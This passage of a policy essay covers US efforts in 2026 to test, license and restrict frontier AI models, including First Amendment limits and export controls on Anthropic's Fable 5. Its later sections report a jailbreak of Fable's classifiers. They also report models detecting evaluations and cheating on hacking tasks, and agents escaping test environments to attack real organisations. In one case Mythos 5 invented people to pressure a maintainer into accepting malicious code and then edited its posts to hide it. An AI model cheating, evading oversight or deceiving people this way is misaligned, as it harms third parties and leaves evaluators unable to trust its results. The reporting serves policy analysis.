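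Several critics of AI regulation therefore base their argument on what a model writes. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that a model's answers are speech, not conduct. TechFreedom, where Barthold is a lawyer, also says that the public has a constitutional right to receive those answers. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, cites cases in which the Supreme Court protected the people receiving information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court upheld Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad, though the foreign government that sent it had no First Amendment rights. If the right belongs to the listener, it can cover a chatbot's answers whether or not the chatbot counts as a speaker.

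Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein accept that listeners have some rights here. But they point out that ChatGPT can call Paul the best Beatle even if its user and everyone at OpenAI disagree, so its answers are not any person's message. They regard a model as a tool for expression, which courts protect less than expression itself.

Courts have barely addressed this question. In 2025 the first judge to consider whether a language model's output is speech said she was "not prepared" to hold that it was, and the case settled. The economist Bryan Caplan, in Bet On It's *LLMs and SCOTUS*, thinks the government should have no more power over AI than over the *New York Times*, but he bets the Supreme Court will side with the government.

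Much of this argument concerns rules about what chatbots may say. TechFreedom's examples are bans on AI companions for children and on expert advice from AI, which a state could enforce only by policing conversations. A law that delays a model's release until someone has tested it differs from these bans, but how much depends on the test. Checking whether a model can break into a simulated network measures what it does. Asking it 600 chemistry questions measures how well it explains a subject, and many of the answers are probably in textbooks. The free-speech objection is therefore stronger against tests of chemical and biological knowledge than against tests of hacking, such as the cyber benchmark in Trump's order.

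In the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londoño (2026) raises the wider concern that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and so threatens protected expression. That threat would exist even if model weights were not speech, because an official can use control over a product to punish a company for its opinions.

### Licensing models and classifying research

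Mark and Scher are more sympathetic to government control than most people who write about the First Amendment. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development. Mark and Scher ask which controls courts would uphold, and distinguish a licence to release a model from a system of secrecy for AI research.

The secrecy system would work like the one for nuclear weapons, where US law treats some research as secret from the moment a scientist does it. Mark and Scher think that applying this to AI would lead to ordinary prior restraints on scientific papers, so the government would have to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. They wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet caused such damage. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 did real harm, but nowhere near irreparable damage to the country.

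Mark and Scher are more optimistic about licensing. They expect courts to treat a licence as an administrative prior restraint even if weights are speech, and courts permit such restraints if the procedure has enough safeguards. If a judge found the tests content-based, the government would have to pass strict scrutiny, which they think it could. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to teach designated terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully. The government did not have to prove that the groups were about to attack the United States.

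*Holder* probably supports a ban less than its defenders want. The people in that case planned to work directly with two groups that the government had already designated as terrorist organizations, and the Court said that they remained free to speak independently on any subject. A company that publishes weights instead offers them to everyone. The case is a better precedent for barring companies from serving particular dangerous customers, a rule that only the developer of a closed model could follow.

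Mark and Scher also raise a problem with their own proposal. Training a model to pass a safety test can change how it behaves on other subjects, because nobody fully understands the training. Researchers who trained models to write insecure code found that some became malicious in unrelated conversations. Safety training can also strengthen a model's political slant. A developer could therefore argue that a narrow test about weapons had changed what its model says about politics. Mark and Scher hope that better training methods will reduce these side effects.

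A ban also faces a limit outside the First Amendment, because courts now expect clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the power to license AI models, and that the Defense Production Act, which Biden's order relied on, exists to secure supplies, not to keep products off the market. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) includes a note that its analysis is outside the supervising team's expertise and is meant as a starting point.

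### Making developers disclose

A legislature worried about prior restraint could require developers to publish information about their models instead of giving the government power to delay release. This also raises a free-speech question, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that courts use one of three standards to review such requirements.

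| Standard | Where it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most orders to say something specific | A compelling purpose and a narrow rule |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech, such as statements about a product | A substantial purpose, which the rule directly serves without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Commercial statements that are purely factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable connection to a substantial purpose, without undue burden |

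The first important AI case concerns AB 2013, a California law that makes developers post summaries of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted material. Elon Musk's company xAI sued as the law took effect in January 2026 and asked a federal court to suspend it. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March.

The judge found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help people compare models before choosing one. He therefore did not apply strict scrutiny. But he applied *Central Hudson* instead of *Zauderer*, which is easier for the state to meet and came out of a case about misleading advertising. He thought it was too early to tell whether the law demanded more than necessary, and he said xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". The law stayed in force, and the company's appeal was still before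 the Ninth Circuit in June.

Laws that require safety assessments may be harder to defend than AB 2013 because an assessment involves judgment. The Ninth Circuit has already blocked a California law that made online services report on their products' risks to children, partly because it made businesses "opine" on those risks. The same reasoning could threaten the risk disclosures in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Courts have also struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger, and experts disagree at least as much about whether a chatbot can help someone make a biological weapon.

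Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask developers for facts. A developer could publish the number of chemistry questions its model answered correctly without saying whether that number was dangerous. The government can also test a model and publish its own conclusions, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, which doesn't require the developer to say anything. Compulsory testing would therefore avoid most of the free-speech problem if the government had no power to block a model's release.

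### What a licence would need

For supporters of testing who want the power to hold a model back, the most useful precedent is a film censorship case. Maryland used to require a board of censors to approve every film before it was shown. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without submitting it, and the state convicted him, although it conceded that the board would have approved the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the procedure gave film-makers too little protection, but it did not rule out examining films in advance.

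Mark and Scher combine *Freedman* with later cases into a list of what a licensing scheme needs. Applied to an AI test, the list would mean roughly this:

- The agency needs clear standards for refusing a model. "Unreasonable risk to national security" would leave officials too much choice, while "completes the whole simulated attack in at least half of its attempts" would give a developer something to check.
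- The agency has to decide quickly. Gottheimer's bill, with its fixed deadline, comes fairly close.
- A developer must be able to get a prompt decision from a judge. A victory after 18 months would be worth little, because the model would be out of date.
- The government has to justify a refusal. Hassett's FDA-style process would put the burden on the wrong side.

The last requirement gives constitutional support to Thierer's complaint about inventions that are "guilty until proven innocent", but only if a model is speech. The government could also meet the requirement more easily than it seems, because its testers would have a record of what the model did, and showing a judge a working attack on a power network is much easier than proving that no such attack is possible. But some of the evidence would be classified, so the developer could not easily rebut it.

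Clear standards also conflict with speed because they need frequent revision as models improve. Mark and Scher describe the usual timeline for an American agency to revise a significant rule. The White House may review a draft for up to 90 days, the public gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House may then review the final version for another 90 days. These steps can take up to eight months, not counting the time spent writing the rule and answering comments. By then the agency could be applying a precise standard that no longer fits current models. Congress could exempt the agency from some of these steps, and exceptions already exist for military matters and emergencies.

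These safeguards would not be necessary if a court found the scheme content-neutral. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city could require permits for large events in its parks without *Freedman*'s procedures, although officials still needed adequate standards. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech and would build First Amendment protections into any licence regardless. That seems sensible, because the safeguards would burden the government little, and without them the whole scheme would depend on an unsettled question.

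### The present arrangement

The Trump administration's scheme would do badly on the requirement of clear standards. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* in October that the government had still not published its testing framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Allen (2026) reports in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, has sued to enforce its request for information about the framework.

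The government can argue that a voluntary scheme restrains nobody. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), where a Rhode Island commission had advised booksellers that certain books were objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, by thezvi, reports that in May 2026 the White House told Anthropic not to give more companies access to Mythos, and that Anthropic complied without finding out whether it had to. The post uses "prior restraint" for any system of federal permission, whether or not the product is speech, and thezvi thinks such a system could be right for the most powerful models if the government ran it well. *Bantam Books* would apply only if a court first decided that a model is speech.

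The June export controls could have led to that decision. Legion LegalTech, a Californian software company, sued after it lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It called the harm "existential", according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. But SAN reports that the company argued only about what export law covers and made no First Amendment claim. Anthropic, which had the strongest claim that the order restricted its speech, did not join the case. It said it was "grateful to the administration for their ongoing partnership", although the order had taken its two best models away from every customer. In a separate dispute, Anthropic had already won a preliminary injunction against the Defense Department after a judge found that the government had probably retaliated against it for its views.

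## Can the executive be trusted with the power to hold a model back?

Many objectors to testing fear that an official who can hold a model back for safety will eventually do so for another reason. The best evidence they have is a judge's findings in Anthropic's case against the Defense Department, in which a federal court in California ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August 2026. The ruling is also evidence that a court can stop such an official. The same administration restricted who could use three new models that summer, without any law written for the purpose, so the events of 2026 are a fair test of that fear.

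### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute began over a contract in autumn 2025, when the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked for the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop them. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a company that might sabotage military systems. He also made a nearly opposite threat, to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply its models.

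When Anthropic refused, Trump denounced the company as "woke" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, which came after two of the three actions it defended. Officials had first argued that Anthropic could tamper with its models after the military installed them, but they backed away from that when it became clear that the company had no such access. Their remaining argument was that Anthropic had forfeited their trust, partly by its hostility in the press. The judge held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, that the company should have had a chance to respond first, and that Hegseth had violated the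 statute he relied on.

The speech in question was Anthropic's own criticism, so the ruling doesn't depend on whether a model is speech. The case also didn't concern a safety test, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind. The case still shows what some officials will do with a power that has "national security" in its name, though a defender of testing could call it irrelevant for these reasons. It also shows how long the remedy takes, since the ruling came six months to the day after Trump's announcement, although the earlier injunction had limited the damage.

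### An order with a disclaimer

The order Trump signed on 2 June gave the government up to 30 days with a model, down from 90 in the draft he dropped in May. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, reports that some industry officials wanted 14 days.

People disagreed about how much had changed. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* quotes David Sacks calling the shorter window "a game changer" because it let laboratories comply without delaying their releases. He added that officials had agreed to apply the order only to models with a real jump in hacking ability, such as Mythos, and not to every new version. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought the two texts were practically the same. In his view, Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger dispute, and the industry feared as much as before that a voluntary system would become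 compulsory.

Sacks's assurance isn't in the order's text, which the Federal Register published in full as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models pass the classified threshold, after consulting other officials. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies, and the developer and the government together choose the "trusted partners" who get early access. The 30 days come before those partners receive the model, and the order sets no limit on how long they may have it before the public does. CyberScoop's summary, like most, describes the period only as 30 days before release.

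The disclaimer in section 3(c) is also narrower than it sounds. It prevents anyone from reading section 3 as authority for a licence, but officials can still use the powers they have under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also denies everyone a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer who faced something like a licence could not sue based on Trump's promise that there would be none.

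The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients that they might not know in advance whether a model qualified, because the criteria were classified and the public could not comment on them. It added that voluntary schemes tend to become mandatory in practice once most of an industry has joined, and that a company that stays out may face informal pressure. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said he would watch for attempts to make companies change their products or terms of service to suit the president. The Pentagon had tried this with Anthropic four months earlier. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology was glad that the order avoided a licensing regime, but warned against using the order to punish companies.

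### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. The main ones are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours before launch trying to get past the safeguards.

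Researchers at Amazon then found a way round one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, telephoned someone in the administration on the Thursday, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026).

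Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, explained on ChinaTalk how the letter worked. It was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. It relied on the concept of a deemed export, under which giving a controlled item to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it abroad. The restriction therefore covered foreigners living in America, including, Fortune reported, Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone.

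An American company now needed a permit to let people use its model. The Commerce Department had acted under export law, so the requirement did not contradict the wording of Trump's order.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of export-control authority of this kind. According to McGuire, the Biden administration had also made rules on exporting models, which the Trump administration was not enforcing. But Biden's officials had generally exempted foreigners inside the United States from controls on emerging technology, because they worried about the effect on American business.

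Anthropic says the letter contained no specific details of the danger and that officials offered only verbal evidence. It spent the next two weeks negotiating and trained a new classifier that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work. On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Officials seem to have gone from a phone call to a shutdown in about a day. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counts 18 days without the models and calls for an option between inaction and a shutdown.

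### The government's side

According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), the official reason was that Amazon's method gave Fable "Mythos-level capabilities". Anthropic itself had thought those capabilities too dangerous to sell widely. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, adds that officials suspected that entities in China could reach advanced American models and use them to attack critical infrastructure. American companies don't officially serve Chinese users, but many researchers there gain access through overseas proxies.

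If the officials were right about the jailbreak, speed mattered more than procedure. Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable, and a criminal could have found the same jailbreak over the weekend. A process with notice, written reasons and a hearing might have taken weeks. The letter took effect within hours, and the government withdrew it once the company had fixed the problem.

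The delay also wasn't expensive by the standards of the formal proposals. If a month's delay costs a large laboratory $100 million in sales, as assumed earlier, 18 days cost about $60 million, less than a routine 30-day review of every model would. That estimate leaves out the harm to customers who had built something on Fable in its first three days, and to all the other laboratories, which didn't know whether they would be next. Companies can plan for a 30-day review, but not for an unexpected letter on a Friday evening.

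The government's case is weakest on whether the jailbreak was dangerous. Anthropic later tested other models and reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws described in Amazon's report. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code exploiting one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If this is right, the jailbreak added almost no risk, and switching Fable off did little to protect anyone. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it also says that researchers at CAISI examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That suggests the letter did not rest on the testers' judgement.

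A rule about nationality was also poorly suited to the danger, because an American criminal can exploit a flaw in a safeguard as easily as a Chinese one can. The order stopped both only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart. A company with better identity checks could legally have kept selling the flawed model to every American.

Officials and Anthropic were also working without an agreed idea of how bad a jailbreak has to be. Anthropic thinks that no developer can yet make a model that nobody can jailbreak, so a rule under which any narrow trick justifies a recall would stop all new releases. It has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, to score a jailbreak on four things:

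- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little skill and effort the attack then needs
- how easily other people could find the trick

Anthropic's tests suggest that Amazon's trick would score low on at least the first two. A published scale like this would have given officials something to apply in June and Anthropic something to dispute. The drawback is that the regulated companies are writing the scale.

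### What the companies agreed to

On the day the controls ended, Anthropic publicly committed to giving the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, assigning its own engineers to help the testers, sharing its intelligence on misuse before publishing it, and supplying computing power for government research. Ghaffary and Eastland (*US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*) saw a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick noted that Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

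These commitments were voluntary in that no law required them. Some only continued nearly two years of cooperation, and Anthropic, which wants compulsory testing, might have made the others anyway. But two of its best products were switched off while it negotiated, and nobody can tell what it would have offered otherwise. The same doubt now applies to every promise a laboratory makes to this government.

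OpenAI's case is clearer because the government issued no order. Sam Altman announced on 26 June, while Fable was still unavailable, that the company would release GPT-5.6 Sol first to partners approved by the administration, because the government had asked it to. OpenAI complied, but said it didn't believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default".

Suppose a laboratory is sure that a judge would eventually find a restriction unlawful, and that it would lose $100 million in sales for each month its model is held back. If it refuses the request, receives an order and wins in six months, as Anthropic did against the Pentagon, it has lost $600 million. If it agrees to a limited release for a few weeks, it loses less than $100 million and stays on good terms with people who buy software and issue licences. It will agree even with an excellent case, unless it expects a judge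 to suspend the order almost at once. A request also leaves nothing to appeal, since there is no document for a court to strike down.

The GPT-5.6 episode counts against the view that the Fable letter in June was further punishment for Anthropic's politics, because within two weeks the White House was also restricting OpenAI. The complaint itself came from Amazon, a big investor in Anthropic. The White House asked OpenAI but gave Anthropic a ninety-minute deadline, though that could be because Fable was already on sale. No court has found an improper motive for the export controls, and the evidence for one is much weaker than it was in the Pentagon case.

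### The framework nobody outside may read

Outsiders know the August testing framework only from press reports. According to the reports Protect Democracy collected for its lawsuit, the government's review takes 30 days. During that time, the model stays in a high-security environment, every use of it is logged, and the company restricts its own employees' access. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

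Sacks had said that laboratories could comply without delaying a release. They could do that if they ran their own checks while the government ran its tests. But if the reports are accurate, the restriction on employees would prevent this, because engineers who can't freely use a model can't finish checking it. The review would then delay the release by a month.

On 7 August Protect Democracy, which says frontier models "should be rigorously tested", asked four federal offices for the text of the scheme, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies. It made the same request about GOLD EAGLE, a new clearinghouse through which AI companies and the government share information on software flaws. By 1 September it had received no records. Only the Office of the National Cyber Director had addressed the substance of the request, saying it would need more than 20 days because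 of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued and asked for the documents by the end of the month. Allen, writing for the group, argues that the executive branch is choosing, without oversight from Congress or anyone else outside, which companies can release their products.

The government has a decent argument for keeping the threshold secret. A developer who knew exactly which hacking tasks counted could train a model to fall just short on them, and a foreign intelligence service would learn what worries the Americans. But Trump's order classifies only the benchmarking. The framework appears to be unclassified, and officials have already shared it with companies. Asked about this, an unnamed White House official said that being unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which isn't a security reason.

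Secrecy also causes practical problems. Protect Democracy's filing mentions California legislators who had to vote on AI standards without seeing the federal ones, and investors who were investing under rules they could not read. Conner says it is also unclear whether a company in the scheme may share its model with foreign governments. UK AISI has had early access to American models, so the answer could determine whether a second group of testers sees them at all.

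### Companies that do not cooperate

In September the administration seemed to be moving away from compulsion. On the 16th Emil Michael opposed regulating AI before release, which he called the European approach, and favoured enforcing existing laws when something goes wrong, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. On the 29th six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, evaluations and audits. Trump described the accord as voluntary but morally binding, according to CNN's Hadas Gold, cited in Știrile ProTV's Romanian report of the meeting, *Un model chinez de IA a oferit instrucțiuni pentru arme biologice*.

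By October Michael was a vice chair of Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, responsible for the government's relations with the laboratories and for how they report incidents. In an interview published on 19 October, he made the threat in the headline of The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. According to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026), Michael agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line and cited the old limits on exporting encryption as a precedent. He added that the executive had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department.

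He also gave his version of June, in which the government discovered that someone had jailbroken an Anthropic model, Anthropic refused to withdraw it, and the company was under export controls within two hours. If he is right, Anthropic had a chance to act before the letter came, which it did not mention in its own account. The two versions are compatible. If Anthropic thought the jailbreak was trivial, it would probably have refused to withdraw its best product, and an official who thought the jailbreak was serious would have noticed only the refusal.

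Michael's September and October positions can also be partly reconciled, since export law is existing law. But enforcing a law normally means punishing people who broke it. Anthropic had declined a request, and neither Michael nor anyone else has named a rule that it broke in June. "Cooperate" could cover anything from fixing a dangerous flaw to dropping the contract terms that started the dispute in February. Michael had also written the memorandum that defended the February actions, and less than two months after the court found those actions unlawful, he was describing how the government might discipline companies again.

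### Worse than a licence?

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute considers the informal arrangement worse than a licence in some respects. He also criticises the FDA, which he thinks has ordered extra reviews of drugs for political reasons. But a statute defines the FDA's powers, and the agency has to base its decisions on specific risks. It also has to explain those decisions in public, where companies and scientists can attack them, which gives officials a reason to make decisions they can defend. Londoño complained in July that, in the Fable case, nobody outside knew what had made the models too dangerous to sell or what then made them safe enough.

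This is the rule-of-law objection, that a government should act on rules it has published beforehand, give its reasons and answer to a court. It differs from the libertarian objection to having to ask permission, which applies even to a lawful licence. The table compares what a company gets from the FDA with what Anthropic got twice in 2026.

| | Drug application to the FDA | Supply chain designation, February–March | Export controls on Fable, June |
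|---|---|---|---|
| Standard known in advance | Yes, safety and effectiveness | Yes, in a statute that Hegseth misapplied | None for jailbreaks |
| Written reasons | Yes | Four pages, mostly after the fact | A letter without specifics |
| Chance to answer first | Yes, over months | None that satisfied the court | A request to withdraw the model, by Michael's account |
| Way to challenge it | Appeal within the agency, then a court | A court, which ruled after six months | Private talks |

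After Michael's interview, Londoño wrote in a second article for the Cato Institute that the threat might be a case of jawboning, in which officials use pressure to get what they have no legal power to order. He noted that companies had repeatedly signed commitments, but nobody had said which agency would judge whether they kept them or what would count as a breach. Meanwhile, the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and planned to treat some ideological bias in AI as a deceptive practice. He feared that a president could use the safety powers against a company the president considered "too woke". Trump had called Anthropic "woke" when he cut it off in February.

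Londoño overstates the case when he says a company cannot turn to the courts. Anthropic sued over the designation and won, partly because the government's record was thin. His point holds better for export controls. Congress has exempted decisions under the main export-control statute from most ordinary court review of agency action, so a company would usually need to bring a constitutional claim or argue that the Commerce Department had exceeded the statute. Legion LegalTech, the software company that sued in June, took the second approach.

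### Deny the power or define it

A libertarian would most naturally conclude that Congress should give these officials no more power. In 2026 the executive used procurement rules, export rules and plain requests to get its way with AI companies, and a testing law would add another tool, possibly a more effective one. Although a formal process can protect a company from an arbitrary official, it can also help that official justify his decision. The judge in the Pentagon case could see the retaliation because officials had so little else to show. If they had produced a classified report that Claude had failed a test, any judge would have found it much harder to look past that report.

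But none of the powers used in 2026 came from a testing law. The Commerce Department stopped Fable using only export law, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 because it was asked to. Even if Congress rejected every testing bill, Michael could still do what he threatened in October. A libertarian who wants to prevent a repeat of Fable has to go beyond opposing testing bills and ask for a law that narrows the export rules so that officials can't use them to pull a consumer product off the American market.

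Londoño partly draws the other conclusion, since he wants Congress to write a narrow statute. Anthropic takes a similar position, though it starts from support for the government's power to block releases. In the statement it issued on the night of 12 June, as its best models were going offline, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe ones, through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

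Whether defining the power would help depends on whether the new rules replaced the improvised ones. If a statute set a standard, a deadline and an appeal but left the export rules alone, officials in a hurry would keep sending letters. Justice Jackson's opinion in the steel seizure case gives some reason to think the statute would help even then. He thought a president's power was weakest when he acted against the will of Congress, so a company that received such a letter after Congress had prescribed another procedure would have a stronger case than Anthropic had in June. The statute would have to say that its procedure was the only one. It would also need an emergency clause, because the government will sometimes be right that it must act quickly, but a determined official would try that clause first as a way around the procedure.

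The events of 2026 give less support to the middle position, which accepts voluntary testing and objects only to coercion. Anthropic voluntarily let the government attack Fable's safeguards before the launch, and that did not protect it three days later. A developer gets little from a voluntary test unless passing it limits what officials can do next, and only a law can guarantee that.

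## Do government tests find dangers that developers miss?

A law that rewarded developers for passing a government test would give the result more weight than it has now, and critics doubt that any result deserves the extra weight. They say an official pass gives false assurance because the public will take it as proof that a model is safe, when the testers have shown only that they looked for dangers and found none. Daniel Lyons made this complaint about government certificates in general, and the testers' own 2026 reports contain some of the best evidence for it.

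### Why a pass may mean little

Testers can't try every request that people will make of a model, so they pick a few dangerous abilities and stop looking when the time or money runs out. UK AISI's largest hacking tests let a model use up to 100 million tokens, and according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model was still improving when it reached that limit. An attacker able to pay for more tokens could presumably get further.

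The model can also change after the test. The version of Mythos Preview that UK AISI tested in April 2026 completed one simulated attack in three of ten attempts and never finished a second, harder one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version completed the first attack in six of ten attempts and the second in three. A certificate for the April version would have been out of date within weeks, although the model still had the same name.

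Safeguards are also hard to certify. Government testers tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but Amazon's researchers still got around one of them within days.

Agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, are harder to test than chatbots. Sayash Kapoor, who led the best-known work on marginal risk, told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026) that nobody has a standard process for testing how safely agents act, even when they only book a flight. Older tests check whether the agent booked the right flight, but Kapoor thinks testers must look at every step, because an agent can make a serious mistake on the way to the right answer.

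Critics can add that the developers identified these risks first. No law required Anthropic or OpenAI to look for them or disclose them. Anthropic announced in April that Mythos was exceptionally good at finding security holes, as Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* recounts, and UK AISI published its check afterwards. In August OpenAI concluded from its own evaluations of Astra and expert assessments that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety framework. It disclosed this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

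### Models that notice the test, and models that cheat

An AI agent can find out that it is in a government test. In a UK AISI experiment from April 2026, researchers put an open-source agent called OpenClaw into a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and took steps to hide whose sandbox it was. According to AISI, the agent still identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. The experiment does not show how often models do this when they have another task.

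A model that notices it is being tested might behave better than it would elsewhere, in which case the testers will miss the bad behaviour. It might also behave worse, if it concludes that nobody real can get hurt. Both effects are hard to measure because the only evidence that a model has noticed a test is in its written reasoning, which is often incomplete. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, decides how much reasoning to write, and it rarely wrote any for the actions that UK AISI most wanted to understand.

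AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as breaking the rules of a task, or going outside its scope, to get the result by a shortcut. The models had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system, within set limits, and nobody prompted them to break the rules. A second AI model read the record of each run and flagged any cheating. All five models tested tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 per cent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8 per cent for Mythos Preview.

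These rates are minimums, since the monitor may have missed some cases, and they apply only to hacking tasks of this kind. More capable models did not cheat more often, which suggests to UK AISI that the details of training matter at least as much as ability. When the researchers asked afterwards, the models called their own cheating wrong less than half the time.

A model that finds the answer to a hacking challenge online has not shown that it can hack, so cheating makes a model look more dangerous than it is. Critics fear the opposite error, false assurance. CAISI searched its old test records and found models that had looked up published solutions to its hacking challenges. UK AISI's staff read the records by hand before they publish a result, and they believe no score they reported came from cheating. Reading the records takes time and doesn't always make a test's results usable. Cheating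 badly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do.

### Accidents during tests

Government tests limited to models ready for release would have come too late to prevent the worst incidents of 2026, which began during developers' own evaluations. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had broken out of one of OpenAI's internal hacking evaluations. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during its evaluations because someone had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

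A government test then went wrong too. On 28 July, UK AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that researchers had run a hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models, to compare two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. Nine of the 10 involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, about a fifth of that model's 43 runs, and one involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

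In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. UK AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

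Much of the fault lay in the test. The institute had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking, and had left the internet open so that agents could download tools. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible unless the agent went beyond its scope. OpenAI points out that the instructions named the networks to attack and several systems to leave alone, but did not explain what use of the open internet was allowed. A week before the alert, UK AISI had published an account of another model that was accidentally given an impossible task and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. The institute accepts that it did not reconsider the risk quickly enough as models improved.

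A libertarian could fairly ask why a law should send every frontier model to a laboratory like UK AISI, which lost control of one. But the Hugging Face and Anthropic accidents happened in companies' own tests, which would continue without any law, and Anthropic's leak lasted longer than UK AISI's, which staff contained within about an hour of discovering it. If the danger appears during training and internal use, that is a reason to examine models earlier. Critics will object to this even more than to a check at release, because it would bring officials into companies' laboratories during development.

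UK AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test. In its next reported test of GPT-6 Astra, it looked for the behaviour seen in the accident, this time in a simulation where no messages could reach real maintainers.

### What the testers measured

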